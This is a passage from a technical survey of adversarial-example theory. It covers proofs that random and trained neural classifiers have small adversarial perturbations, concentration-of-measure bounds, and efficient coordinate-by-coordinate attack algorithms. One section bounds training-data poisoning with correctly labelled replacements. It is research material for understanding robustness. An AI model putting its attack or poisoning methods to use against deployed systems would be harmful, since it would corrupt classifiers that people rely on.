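The output $f(x)$ is a sum of $k$ independent terms with random signs. Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound for such sums, shows that $f(x)$ is very unlikely to be much larger than a constant. In a wide ReLU network, $f(x)$ is approximately normal with variance $\tfrac12$, so its typical size is about 0.7.

The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^k a_\ell\,\psi'(w_\ell\cdot x)\,w_\ell.$$

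We find the gradient's length by splitting each $w_\ell$ into a part along $x$ and a part at right angles to $x$. The factor $\psi'(w_\ell\cdot x)$ depends only on the part along $x$. Once we fix the parts along $x$, the component of the gradient at right angles to $x$ is a Gaussian vector in $d-1$ dimensions, whose length is nearly constant. For ReLU, the gradient's length is also close to 0.7.

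If $f$ were exactly linear, its sign would change at distance $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. For ReLU networks, this ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so a step of length 2 along the gradient would be long enough to change the sign for about 95% of random networks. In 3,072 dimensions, that step is 3.6% of the input's length.

But $f$ is not linear, and the direction of the step depends on the weights, so a bound for a step fixed in advance does not apply. Bubeck and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for all steps of length up to $R$ at once. For a smooth activation, one fixed step and one fixed direction $v$, the component of the gradient along $v$ changes by only about $R/d$. Covering all pairs of steps and directions takes roughly $e^{2d}$ points, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and a union bound over these points raises the estimate to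 about $R/\sqrt d$. For constant $R$, this is still negligible compared with a gradient of constant length. The function is therefore nearly linear throughout the ball, so the attacker's single gradient step does what it would do to a linear function.

ReLU needs a separate argument because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron's input crosses zero. A fixed step of length 2 in 3,072 dimensions turns the input by only about 2 degrees, which switches about 1.1% of the neurons on or off. Bubeck and colleagues bound the number of switches over the whole ball. Their ReLU proof requires the width $k$ to be at least a constant times $d\log^2 d$ and well below $\exp(d^{0.24})$, while their proof for smooth activations allows any large width less than exponential in $d$.

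A random step of length 2 typically changes the output by only $2\times0.7/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.026$ and flips the sign in about 1.1% of networks, compared with 95% for the gradient step.

Bubeck and colleagues also point out that ReLU networks have a universal perturbation, whose direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ does not depend on the input. It works because ReLU$(t)=\tfrac12t+\tfrac12|t|$, so the network is the sum of a linear function and an even one. The linear part has slope $\tfrac12$ in that direction, compared with 0.7 for the full network along its gradient, so the universal step has to be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step. The sign of the step still depends on which class the attacker wants to leave.

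In experiments with 100 random networks and 100 inputs for each, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output in every case once $d$ and $k$ exceeded 50. The required step size, as a multiple of the gradient, stayed about the same as $d$ and $k$ grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, although the deeper ones needed larger $d$ and $k$ before every attack succeeded.

### Other widths and architectures

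*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had already covered ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The proof shows that the gradient's length stays above a positive constant throughout a ball around the input, and it does not need the network to be nearly linear there. A short move switches off few of the strongly active neurons, and the rest still carry the signal. An attacker who follows the gradient in small steps therefore changes the output at a steady rate until its sign flips. Averaging over inputs then shows that, for any data distribution, most random networks are fragile at most inputs.

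They argue that this explains more than a proof based on the geometry of the data, which applies to every classifier. Their theorem also covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists. These are the interesting cases because people easily recognize attacked images.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step attack to networks of any fixed depth. The layers may widen and narrow, provided the narrowest is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. After a narrow layer, the image of a ball of inputs has no more dimensions than that layer has neurons, so the proof covers the image there, where covering it takes the fewest points. The bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

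*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width, which came from the proofs. An attacker who takes one gradient step uses only one direction, which depends on the weight matrix only through a few of its projections. Once we fix those projections, the rest of the matrix is still Gaussian and independent of the attack, so we don't need a covering argument. The theorem holds for nearly any activation function and for infinitely wide networks. The scale of the input can matter. For example, if the activation is zero below 1 and the input is much shorter than $\sqrt d$, every neuron stays off and small perturbations have no effect.

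The result for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, derives it from an isoperimetric inequality for the group of rotations. If rotating the input does not change the distribution of the first layer, a fixed input is equivalent to a randomly rotated copy of itself. With odd activation functions, meaning $\psi(-t)=-\psi(t)$, the network's output has each sign on half of the rotated copies. The inequality then implies that nearly every copy is close to one on which the output has the opposite sign.

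This argument works for any later layers that are independent of the first, but it doesn't show how to find the perturbation. The constant is also worse. With a fully connected first layer, 3,072 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, the perturbation's norm can be up to 23% of the input's.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, recover the one-step attack and the short distance for convolutional networks with smooth activations. A convolution has far fewer random weights than a full matrix of the same size, too few to support a covering argument over the whole input space. The proof instead uses Fourier analysis to split the convolution into one small block per frequency, applies a covering argument to each block, and combines the results with a union bound.

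| Result | Activation | Depth | Widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | fixed | each layer much narrower than the one before | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth or ReLU | two layers | less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU also more than about $d\log^2d$ | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | fixed | narrowest above a power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
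| Montanari and Wu | nearly any | fixed | any, if all grow with $d$ | one step |
| Daniely | odd | any | convolutional first layer, no limit on widths | existence only |
| Daniely | ReLU | fixed | convolutional, more channels than the logarithm of the input size | existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | smooth | fixed | convolutional, channels not growing much between layers | one step |

The convolutional theorems do not fit standard image classifiers well. They require the input to have many channels (values at each position), but a colour photograph has three. Image networks also usually add channels from layer to layer, which the 2026 theorem allows only to a limited extent.

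### Very deep networks

Random networks have adversarial examples only if their depth is limited. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a random ReLU network has at least $d^3$ layers and suitable widths, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is nearly the same for every input of a given length and never changes sign, so it has no adversarial examples. For $d=3{,}072$ this means about 29 billion layers. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity falls between fixed depth and depths this large.

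This happens because every random ReLU layer pulls its inputs towards a common direction. By the formula they use, two inputs at 90° to each other are 71° apart after one very wide layer, 60° after two, and about 5° after a hundred.

The gradient does not vanish. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, and at a fixed input the gradient's direction is uniformly random. The ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is therefore about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ at every depth, just as in a two-layer network. But in a very deep network, the gradient's direction changes so quickly with the input that a step along it barely changes the output. A large gradient therefore makes a network easy to attack only if its direction stays nearly constant over the whole step.

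Montanari and Wu add that this example is special because the network gives every input the same label. A deep random network that gave each label to a substantial share of inputs would still have adversarial examples, by isoperimetry, but a single gradient step might no longer find them.

### The steepest point and a typical point

At fixed depth, the worst point of a random network is hardly steeper than a typical one. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that for sufficiently wide networks without biases, the Lipschitz constant is within constant factors of

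$$\sqrt{\ln(eL)}\times(\text{the gradient's length at a fixed input}),$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The square root is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. An earlier upper bound, in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), grew exponentially with depth.

Multiplying operator norms again gives a far worse estimate, about 33,000 for ten wide square layers with the usual ReLU scaling, which keeps the average squared length of a signal constant from layer to layer. For networks with biases, the best upper bound is looser, with roughly $\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N}$ in place of $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, where $N$ is the width.

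This rules out a few extremely steep places, like those in the example of the thin parallel sheets, as an explanation of fragility. A random network is about equally steep everywhere, so its gradient at one input shows roughly how steep it is at any other.

The same near-linearity allows $\ell_\infty$ attacks to succeed with small changes to the input. If an attacker changes every coordinate by the same amount, with signs taken from the gradient, a change of about 1.5% of a typical coordinate's size is enough in half of all random two-layer ReLU networks with 3,072 inputs.

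### The same distance as a guarantee

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a bound in the other direction for networks whose hidden layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For any given input $x$ with $n$ entries, the nearest point where the output changes sign is then very probably at least a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt n$ away, up to logarithmic factors.

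That is the distance at which the attacks succeed, so the shortest successful attacks are of this order. Whether the network counts as robust depends on what this distance is compared with. As $n$ grows, the norm of the input grows while the distance to the boundary stays roughly constant, so the change an attacker needs becomes a vanishing fraction of the input's norm. De Palma and colleagues instead compare the distance with a geometric limit: for some simple data distributions, no classifier with a fixed error rate can do better than this order of magnitude. That comparison is less reassuring for photographs, where human vision suggests that much greater robustness is possible.

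The guaranteed radius is too small to be useful. Allowing a 10% chance of failure, the safe $\ell_2$ radius for a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs is 0.0008. The linear estimate for a ReLU network without biases is 0.13, about 160 times as large. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constant is not sharp.

The same theorem also bounds the distance to a sign change along a direction fixed before the weights are drawn. With probability at least 90%, the sign of the output stays the same along that direction for at least 6% of the input's length, or 3.4 units in this example. This 6% does not shrink as $n$ grows. A gradient step of 3.4 units would flip the sign of a two-layer ReLU network's output about 99.9% of the time.

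### After training

A theorem about most weights can have exceptions, like a theorem about most inputs, and training is a search for exceptional weights. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark showed that adversarial training finds some that are partly robust.

Ordinary training seems to leave the distance to the boundary at about the same order of magnitude. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, scaling the images to length 28 so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d = 1$. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long. De Palma and colleagues found that the distances were very similar for trained and random networks on MNIST, but that training shortened them by about a factor of three on CIFAR-10.

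Similar distances do not establish a common cause, but near-linearity also makes the more specific prediction that one gradient step should work almost as well as many. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that near-linearity explains adversarial examples, and they supported this by showing that single gradient steps fooled trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical support for the same hypothesis. The success of Sutton and colleagues' single-gradient attacks also fits the prediction, although many of those steps were probably longer than necessary.

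Bubeck and colleagues note, however, that networks trained to resist single-step attacks can withstand one gradient step and still fail under several. Near inputs where this happens, the network has adversarial examples even though it cannot be close to linear over the length of the attack. Near-linearity is therefore enough to make a network fragile, but it isn't necessary.

Proofs about trained networks cover only special cases. De Palma and colleagues consider an idealized learner whose training labels come from an unknown random network. The learner draws its own network from the same distribution, restricted to networks that reproduce those labels. Averaged over the unknown network, the learned network has the same distribution as an untrained one, so the distance from an input to the decision boundary is also distributed as in an untrained network. The proof does not cover real photographs,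 because their labels do not come from a random network.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and Dirksen and colleagues leave the Lipschitz constants of trained ReLU networks to future work. Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved a theorem about gradient training in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). As Montanari and Wu summarize it, if a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, classifies all the training data correctly, it is non-robust in a stronger sense than the random networks. The theorem requires at most $\sqrt d$ training examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the network. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, so the limit is 55 examples, but the dataset has 50,000 training images.

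## Proofs that concentrated data make adversarial examples unavoidable

The theorems about random networks assume nothing about the data. Another family of theorems puts its conditions on the data and almost none on the classifier, which can be a trained network, a person or any other rule that assigns labels. Most of these theorems rest on one argument:

1. The data distribution is concentrated, so any set with at least half of the probability expands to contain nearly all of it within a short distance.
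2. The classifier is wrong on a set $E$ whose probability is small but not negligible.
3. In a concentrated distribution, even a set as small as $E$ expands to fill most of the space.

Most inputs therefore lie near a misclassified one. Because the classifier is right about most inputs, this includes most of the inputs it classifies correctly.

Step 3 needs a proof because the first premise covers only sets with at least half of the probability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a short proof using the concentration function $\alpha$. Choose $b_1$ so that $\alpha(b_1)$ is smaller than the error rate $\mu(E)$, and suppose that $E_{b_1}$ had at most half of the probability. The set $S$ of points outside $E_{b_1}$ would then have at least half, so expanding $S$ by $b_1$ would leave out at most $\alpha(b_1)$. Since this is less than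 $\mu(E)$, some point of $E$ would lie within $b_1$ of $S$. But every point of $S$ is farther than $b_1$ from $E$, a contradiction. So $E_{b_1}$ has more than half of the probability, and expanding it by a further $b_2$ leaves out at most $\alpha(b_2)$.

### Exact distances for Gaussian data

For standard Gaussian data, the isoperimetric inequality gives the best possible bound:

$$\mu(E_r)\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))+r\big),$$

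where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The left side is the adversarial risk at distance $r$ under the error-region definition. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$. A distance of 2.33 brings the sum to zero and the risk to at least 50%, and a distance of 4.65 brings the risk to at least 99%. A typical input in 3,072 dimensions has length 55, so these distances are about 4% and 8% of its length.

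Greater accuracy helps only slowly:

| Error rate | Distance for 50% risk | As a share of typical length | Distance for 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% | 6.05 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% | 8.32 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 9.26 | 16.7% | 11.59 |

A classifier would need an error rate below $10^{-168}$ to keep half of all inputs at least half a typical length away from any error.

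Half-spaces expand most slowly, so for them the bound is an equality. Suppose a classifier's 1% of errors is split evenly between two opposite half-spaces, $x_1>2.58$ and $x_1<-2.58$. The adversarial risk at distance 2.33 is then 80% instead of 50%, because an input can reach an error on either side. Scattering the errors more finely raises the risk further, as the example of the thin parallel sheets showed. The most robust classifier with a 1% error rate therefore has all its errors on one side of a single flat boundary, and half of all inputs still lie within 2.33 of an error. On this distribution, no training method can reduce the adversarial risk at that distance below 50% without also reducing the error rate.

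The two-step proof doesn't use the shape of the slowest-expanding set, so it gives worse constants. With the bound $\alpha(r)\le e^{-r^2/2}$, it guarantees 99% risk at a distance of 6.07, while the exact distance is 4.65. But it works for any distribution with a known bound on $\alpha$.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which every point has an unambiguous true label. The data lie on two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point is on.

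The data as a whole are not concentrated, since the inner sphere has half the probability and expanding it by 0.2 reaches no point of the outer sphere. Each sphere is concentrated, however, so the argument works within one class. Among subsets of a sphere with equal probability, caps expand most slowly, and one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The distances from the Gaussian case therefore apply here once divided by $\sqrt n$. If a classifier is correct on a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$. For $p=99\%$ and $n=500$, this is 0.10.

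This theorem uses the error-region definition. All points on the inner sphere have the same true label, so the other two definitions are equivalent to it for correctly classified points, as long as the attacker stays on the sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, yet an attack that moved only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the network's true error rate was one in ten million, no classifier with the same error rate could have an average distance above about 0.23.

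They also trained networks of other designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. The networks were fragile on this task because they made any errors at all, and arranging the same number of errors differently would have helped little. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a method for making an accurate classifier provably robust. On the concentric spheres, the distance it guarantees falls short of the optimum by a factor that depends on the error rate and the risk allowed.

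### Lévy families

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument from particular distributions to normal Lévy families. These are sequences of spaces, one for each dimension $n$, whose concentration functions satisfy

$$\alpha_n(b)\le k_1e^{-k_2b^2n}$$

for fixed constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. The sphere, the cube and the suitably scaled Gaussian distribution are examples, and so is the group of rotations that Daniely used for random convolutional networks. With a constant error rate, a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to bring the adversarial risk close to 1.

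Other statements of the result have $\sqrt n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ only because they scale distance differently. The formula above assumes that typical distances between points stay near 1 as $n$ grows. Under Hamming distance, which counts the coordinates that differ, typical distances grow in proportion to $n$, so the perturbation grows like $\sqrt n$. In both cases, the ratio of the perturbation to a typical distance is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

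For Hamming distance, the result covers every distribution with independent coordinates, through an inequality of Talagrand:

$$\mu(E_b)\ge1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu(E)}.$$

With 3,072 coordinates and a 1% error rate, at least 99% of inputs can be turned into errors by changing at most 169 coordinates (5.5%). The theorem doesn't limit how much each coordinate changes. With an error rate of one in a million, the number of coordinates rises only to 238.

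These theorems use the error-region definition, but Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a version for changed predictions. That version applies even to a classifier that makes no errors, provided that no single label covers almost all of the probability.

The same inequality applies to training data, because a training set of $m$ independent examples is a point with $m$ independent coordinates. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing a model with some bad property, such as misclassifying a particular image. With 50,000 examples, an attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to at least 99% by replacing at most 679 examples. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

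### Transport inequalities

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the isoperimetric inequality with a condition about moving probability from place to place. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the inputs in one class, and let $\nu$ be any other distribution. The condition, Talagrand's transport inequality, is

$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

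$W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much $\nu$ differs from $\mu$. The number $\sigma$ acts as the natural noise level of the class.

A classical argument of Katalin Marton turns this condition into a statement about expansions. Let $B$ be the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a different label from that of the class, and let $C$ be the set of points farther than $\varepsilon$ from $B$. Restricting $\mu$ to $B$ gives a distribution whose relative entropy is $\ln(1/\mu(B))$, and the same holds for $C$. By the transport inequality, one can move the probability from $C$ to all of $\mu$ and from there to $B$ at a total cost of at most

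$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1{\mu(C)}}+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1{\mu(B)}}.$$

But every point of $C$ is more than $\varepsilon$ from $B$, so this sum must be at least $\varepsilon$. If $B$ has probability 1% and $\varepsilon=6.07\sigma$, then $C$ has probability at most 1%, as in the two-step proof.

Dohmatob's condition holds for spheres and for Gaussian distributions with unequal variances, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. If a distribution satisfies the condition, so does its image under a map with Lipschitz constant $L$, with $\sigma$ multiplied by $L$. The uniform distribution on a cube is such an image of a Gaussian. But if the data spread ten times as far in one direction as in the others, a classifier's errors can lie at the far end of that direction, and the guaranteed distance, which depends on the largest standard deviation, is ten times as long.

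Dohmatob also states a version for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations in which the distances shrink by a factor of $\sqrt n$, but it cannot hold for every classifier. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier errs exactly when $x_1>2.33$. The stated bound implies that at least 99% of inputs have an adversarial perturbation that changes no coordinate by more than 0.11. But changing $x_1$ by 0.11 creates an error only if $x_1$ already exceeds 2.22, which is true of only 1.3% of inputs. The stronger bound can hold for classifiers that spread their weight over all coordinates, such as the averaging classifier in Dohmatob's opening example.

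The theorem uses the original-label definition, but it still requires the classifier to make errors. It measures $B$ under the distribution of the class, so if the classifier is always right on that class, $\mu(B)=0$ and the guaranteed distance is infinite.

### Smooth generative models

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between bounds that follow from test error and bounds that hold for every classifier. It points out that in the second case the geometry of the problem alone produces the adversarial examples.

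Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a result that needs no errors. They assume that each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector of $k$ hidden variables and $g$ is a smooth map, as in many image generators. In the simplest case $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. A classifier of images then also divides the space of hidden variables into regions, one for each label, and the Gaussian inequality applies to those regions:

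$$P(\text{another label within }\eta)\ge\sum_i\Big[\Phi\Big(a_i+\frac\eta L\Big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big],$$

where $\Phi(a_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives a label other than $i$.

If two labels are equally common, at least half of all images lie within $0.67L$ of an image with the other label. For ten equally common labels the distance is $0.36L$, and for a thousand it is $0.20L$. With $g$ scaled so that images are on average as long as the hidden vectors, a typical image has length about $\sqrt k$. Relative to image length, the distance bound therefore depends on $L$ and the number of hidden variables, but not on the number of pixels.

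The bound is exact for a classifier that splits the space of hidden variables into two half-spaces, if $g$ stretches distances by exactly $L$. Its boundary can still be very curved in the space of images.

Fawzi and colleagues prove the bound for perturbed images that the generator could itself have produced. The bound also holds for an attacker who can leave that set, since this attacker has more perturbations to choose from. However, one can modify any classifier to first replace its input with the nearest image the generator can produce. If the original classifier withstands perturbations of a given size within the set, the modified one withstands unrestricted perturbations of at least half that size. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree share most of their adversarial perturbations. If the classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of images, requiring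 one perturbation to change both labels lowers the bound on the probability by at most $2\delta$.

Because this theorem uses the changed-prediction definition, it covers perfect classifiers and human vision. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many hidden variables, small changes would alter the labels that people give to most images. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, no generator of this kind describes natural images.

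A generator that jumps from one class to another would avoid the contradiction. The theorem still covers such generators, but it doesn't guarantee that adversarial perturbations shorter than the jump exist.

### Bounded densities on the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in the cube $[0,1]^n$, with one coordinate for each pixel value. They assume that the probability density of class $c$ never exceeds $U_c$, where a uniform distribution has density 1, and that the classifier assigns label $c$ to at most half of the cube's volume. A random input from class $c$ is then misclassified or has an adversarial perturbation of $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

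$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The proof takes the part of the cube with labels other than $c$ and expands it by $\varepsilon$. That part fills at least half of the volume, so the expanded set leaves out very little. The points left out are the safe ones, and the probability that a point from class $c$ is among them is at most $U_c$ times their volume.

For a uniform class, moving an input by a distance of 0.71 is enough to cause misclassification for 99% of inputs, although the diagonal of the cube is 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions. If the attacker may change individual values by any amount, a similar bound shows that changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough.

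The result weakens quickly if the class is less spread out. If a class is uniform on a smaller cube that covers 80% of the brightness range in each coordinate, its density is $1.25^{3072}$, or about $10^{298}$, and the distance for 99% of inputs rises to 10.4. If the cube covers only half of the range, the distance is 18.4. Few people would call a change of that size small, since it corresponds to changing every pixel value by about a third of the full brightness range.

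Adding pixels does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. Shafahi and colleagues consider replacing every pixel of an image with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier becomes exactly $b$ times as long, as does the image. The number of dimensions rises by a factor of $b^2$, but $U_c$ rises just enough to offset this.

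The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, because the distance it guarantees is no smaller than the $\ell_2$ distance. Shafahi and colleagues show that this weakness isn't an artefact of their proof. For example, if the boundary cuts the cube in half at $x_1=\frac12$, only inputs whose first coordinate is within 0.03 of one half can reach it with an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.03.

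Shafahi and colleagues' theorem and Dohmatob's both use the original-label definition, but only the former covers perfect classifiers. Dohmatob starts from the probability that the classifier gives an input from class $c$ another label, which is zero for a perfect classifier. The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues uses the volume of inputs that the classifier gives other labels, which is at least one half whether or not the classifier makes errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list the cube theorem under the changed-prediction definition, but the two definitions agree for inputs that the classifier gets right.

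| Theorem | Condition on the data | Definition of adversarial | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | uniform on each of two spheres | error region | no |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | normal Lévy family | error region | no |
| Dohmatob | transport inequality within a class | original label | no |
| Fawzi and colleagues | smooth image of a Gaussian | changed prediction | yes |
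| Shafahi and colleagues | bounded density on a cube or sphere | original label | yes |

### Ways to escape the theorems

Theorems that assume a classifier makes some errors do not apply to a classifier that makes none. For the concentric spheres, one simple error-free classifier compares the length of the input with 1.15. No perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer, whatever the direction or the number of dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives another classifier for this task from the distances between data points. The paper reports that this classifier makes almost no errors even under attack and needs only a modest amount of training data.

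A neural network can find a perfect solution too, but it may need a great deal of data. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that squares its hidden values, so that its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_i\alpha_iz_i^2=1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, they all did. With a million points, 325 coefficients were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was only $10^{-20}$. On a typical input the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel, but an attacker can put most of the input's length along one bad axis.

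When Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training minimizes the average loss, which can keep falling while the loss on the worst inputs rises.

The cube theorem has a different loophole because it gives no useful bound when the images of a class lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, where the density is infinite. A finite density can also be too large for the bound to be useful, as it is for a localised distribution, which has most of its mass in an exponentially small volume. Shafahi and colleagues suggest making the density finite by adding a little random noise to each pixel before attacking the image. The theorem then applies, but perhaps not usefully. Noise spread over a tenth of the brightness range limits the density only to $10^{3072}$. At that density the guaranteed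 distance is 33.6, longer than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube.

The proof also does not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", since such a classifier need not assign a class to most of the cube. An attacker could still push images into the region where the classifier gives no answer.

The theorems that cover perfect classifiers count a change in the predicted label as an adversarial example even when the prediction is correct because the true label has changed too. They describe a real weakness only if the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, which has to be shown separately.

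The error-region definition only partly avoids this problem, because the perturbation may still have changed the true label. In that case, the attacker may have found one of the classifier's ordinary mistakes on a different kind of object.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible", partly because real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere.

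### From existence to an efficient attack

A theorem can guarantee that an error exists near an input without giving a practical way to find it. If the error set $E$ is a half-space, the search is easy because the same direction leads to errors from every input. But the theorems allow $E$ to have any shape, and trying random points near the input fails even for a half-space. Cryptography relies on problems whose solutions exist but take too long to find, so researchers asked whether classifiers could be made secure in the same way.

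Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that for one large class of problems, robust learning cannot rely on limits to the adversary's computing power. If the input has $n$ independent coordinates and the classifier has a constant error rate, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an error by changing about $\sqrt n$ coordinates. In this result, called computational concentration of measure, the algorithm finds the nearby point that ordinary concentration only proves to exist.

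The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the input would end up in $E$ if all the later coordinates were redrawn, by sampling many random completions and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. If some new value for the current coordinate would raise this chance by at least $\lambda$, the algorithm uses the value that raises it most. It also replaces the current value if keeping it would lower the chance by at least $\lambda$. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone.

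Each unchanged coordinate moves the chance of $E$ by less than $\lambda$, sometimes up and sometimes down, so together they move it by only about $\lambda\sqrt n$. If $E$ has probability one half, a value of $\lambda$ somewhat below $1/\sqrt n$ keeps their combined effect small. Roughly $\sqrt n$ deliberate changes then raise the chance to 1.

This argument gives no useful bound when the error rate $p$ is small. The fluctuations have to stay below $p$, so $\lambda$ must be about $p/\sqrt n$ and the number of changes grows to about $\sqrt n/p$. Once $p$ is below $1/\sqrt n$, that exceeds the number of coordinates, $n$. For $n=3{,}072$ this threshold is about 1.8%, ignoring constants, and many classifiers have lower error rates.

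Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed the limit by comparing ratios instead of differences. Their algorithm changes a coordinate if doing so multiplies the chance by at least $e^\lambda$, or if keeping it would divide the chance by at least that much. A chance that starts above zero therefore cannot fall to zero. When no coordinates remain, the chance must be 0 or 1, so it is 1 and the input is in $E$.

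To count the changes, they follow the logarithm of the chance. It has to rise from $\ln p$ to 0. Each change raises it by at least $\lambda$, and the coordinates left alone lower it by at most $\lambda^2/2$ each on average. The expected number of changes $N$ therefore satisfies

$$\lambda N-\frac{n\lambda^2}2\le\ln\frac1p,$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives $N\le\sqrt{2n\ln(1/p)}$. For 3,072 coordinates and a 1% error rate, this is 168 changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues' existence proof gives an average distance of at most $\sqrt{n\ln(1/p)/2}$, or 84 changes, so the bound for the algorithm is only twice as large. A practical version has to estimate the chances and gives up if one becomes too small to estimate, which Etesami and colleagues prove is rare.

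They also prove that two simpler kinds of attack need exponentially many queries. One fixes all its queries in advance, and the other queries only points within the distance at which it is meant to find an error. The second result does not apply to their own algorithm, because its random completions usually lie far from the original input, even though its final answer is close.

The results extend to Gaussian data if perturbations are measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Etesami and colleagues represent each Gaussian coordinate by a string of $n$ random bits, since the number of ones is roughly normal. They attack the bits and convert the result back to Gaussian coordinates. The method also makes the attacks on training data efficient, and it lets the attacker decide about each training example without seeing the later ones.

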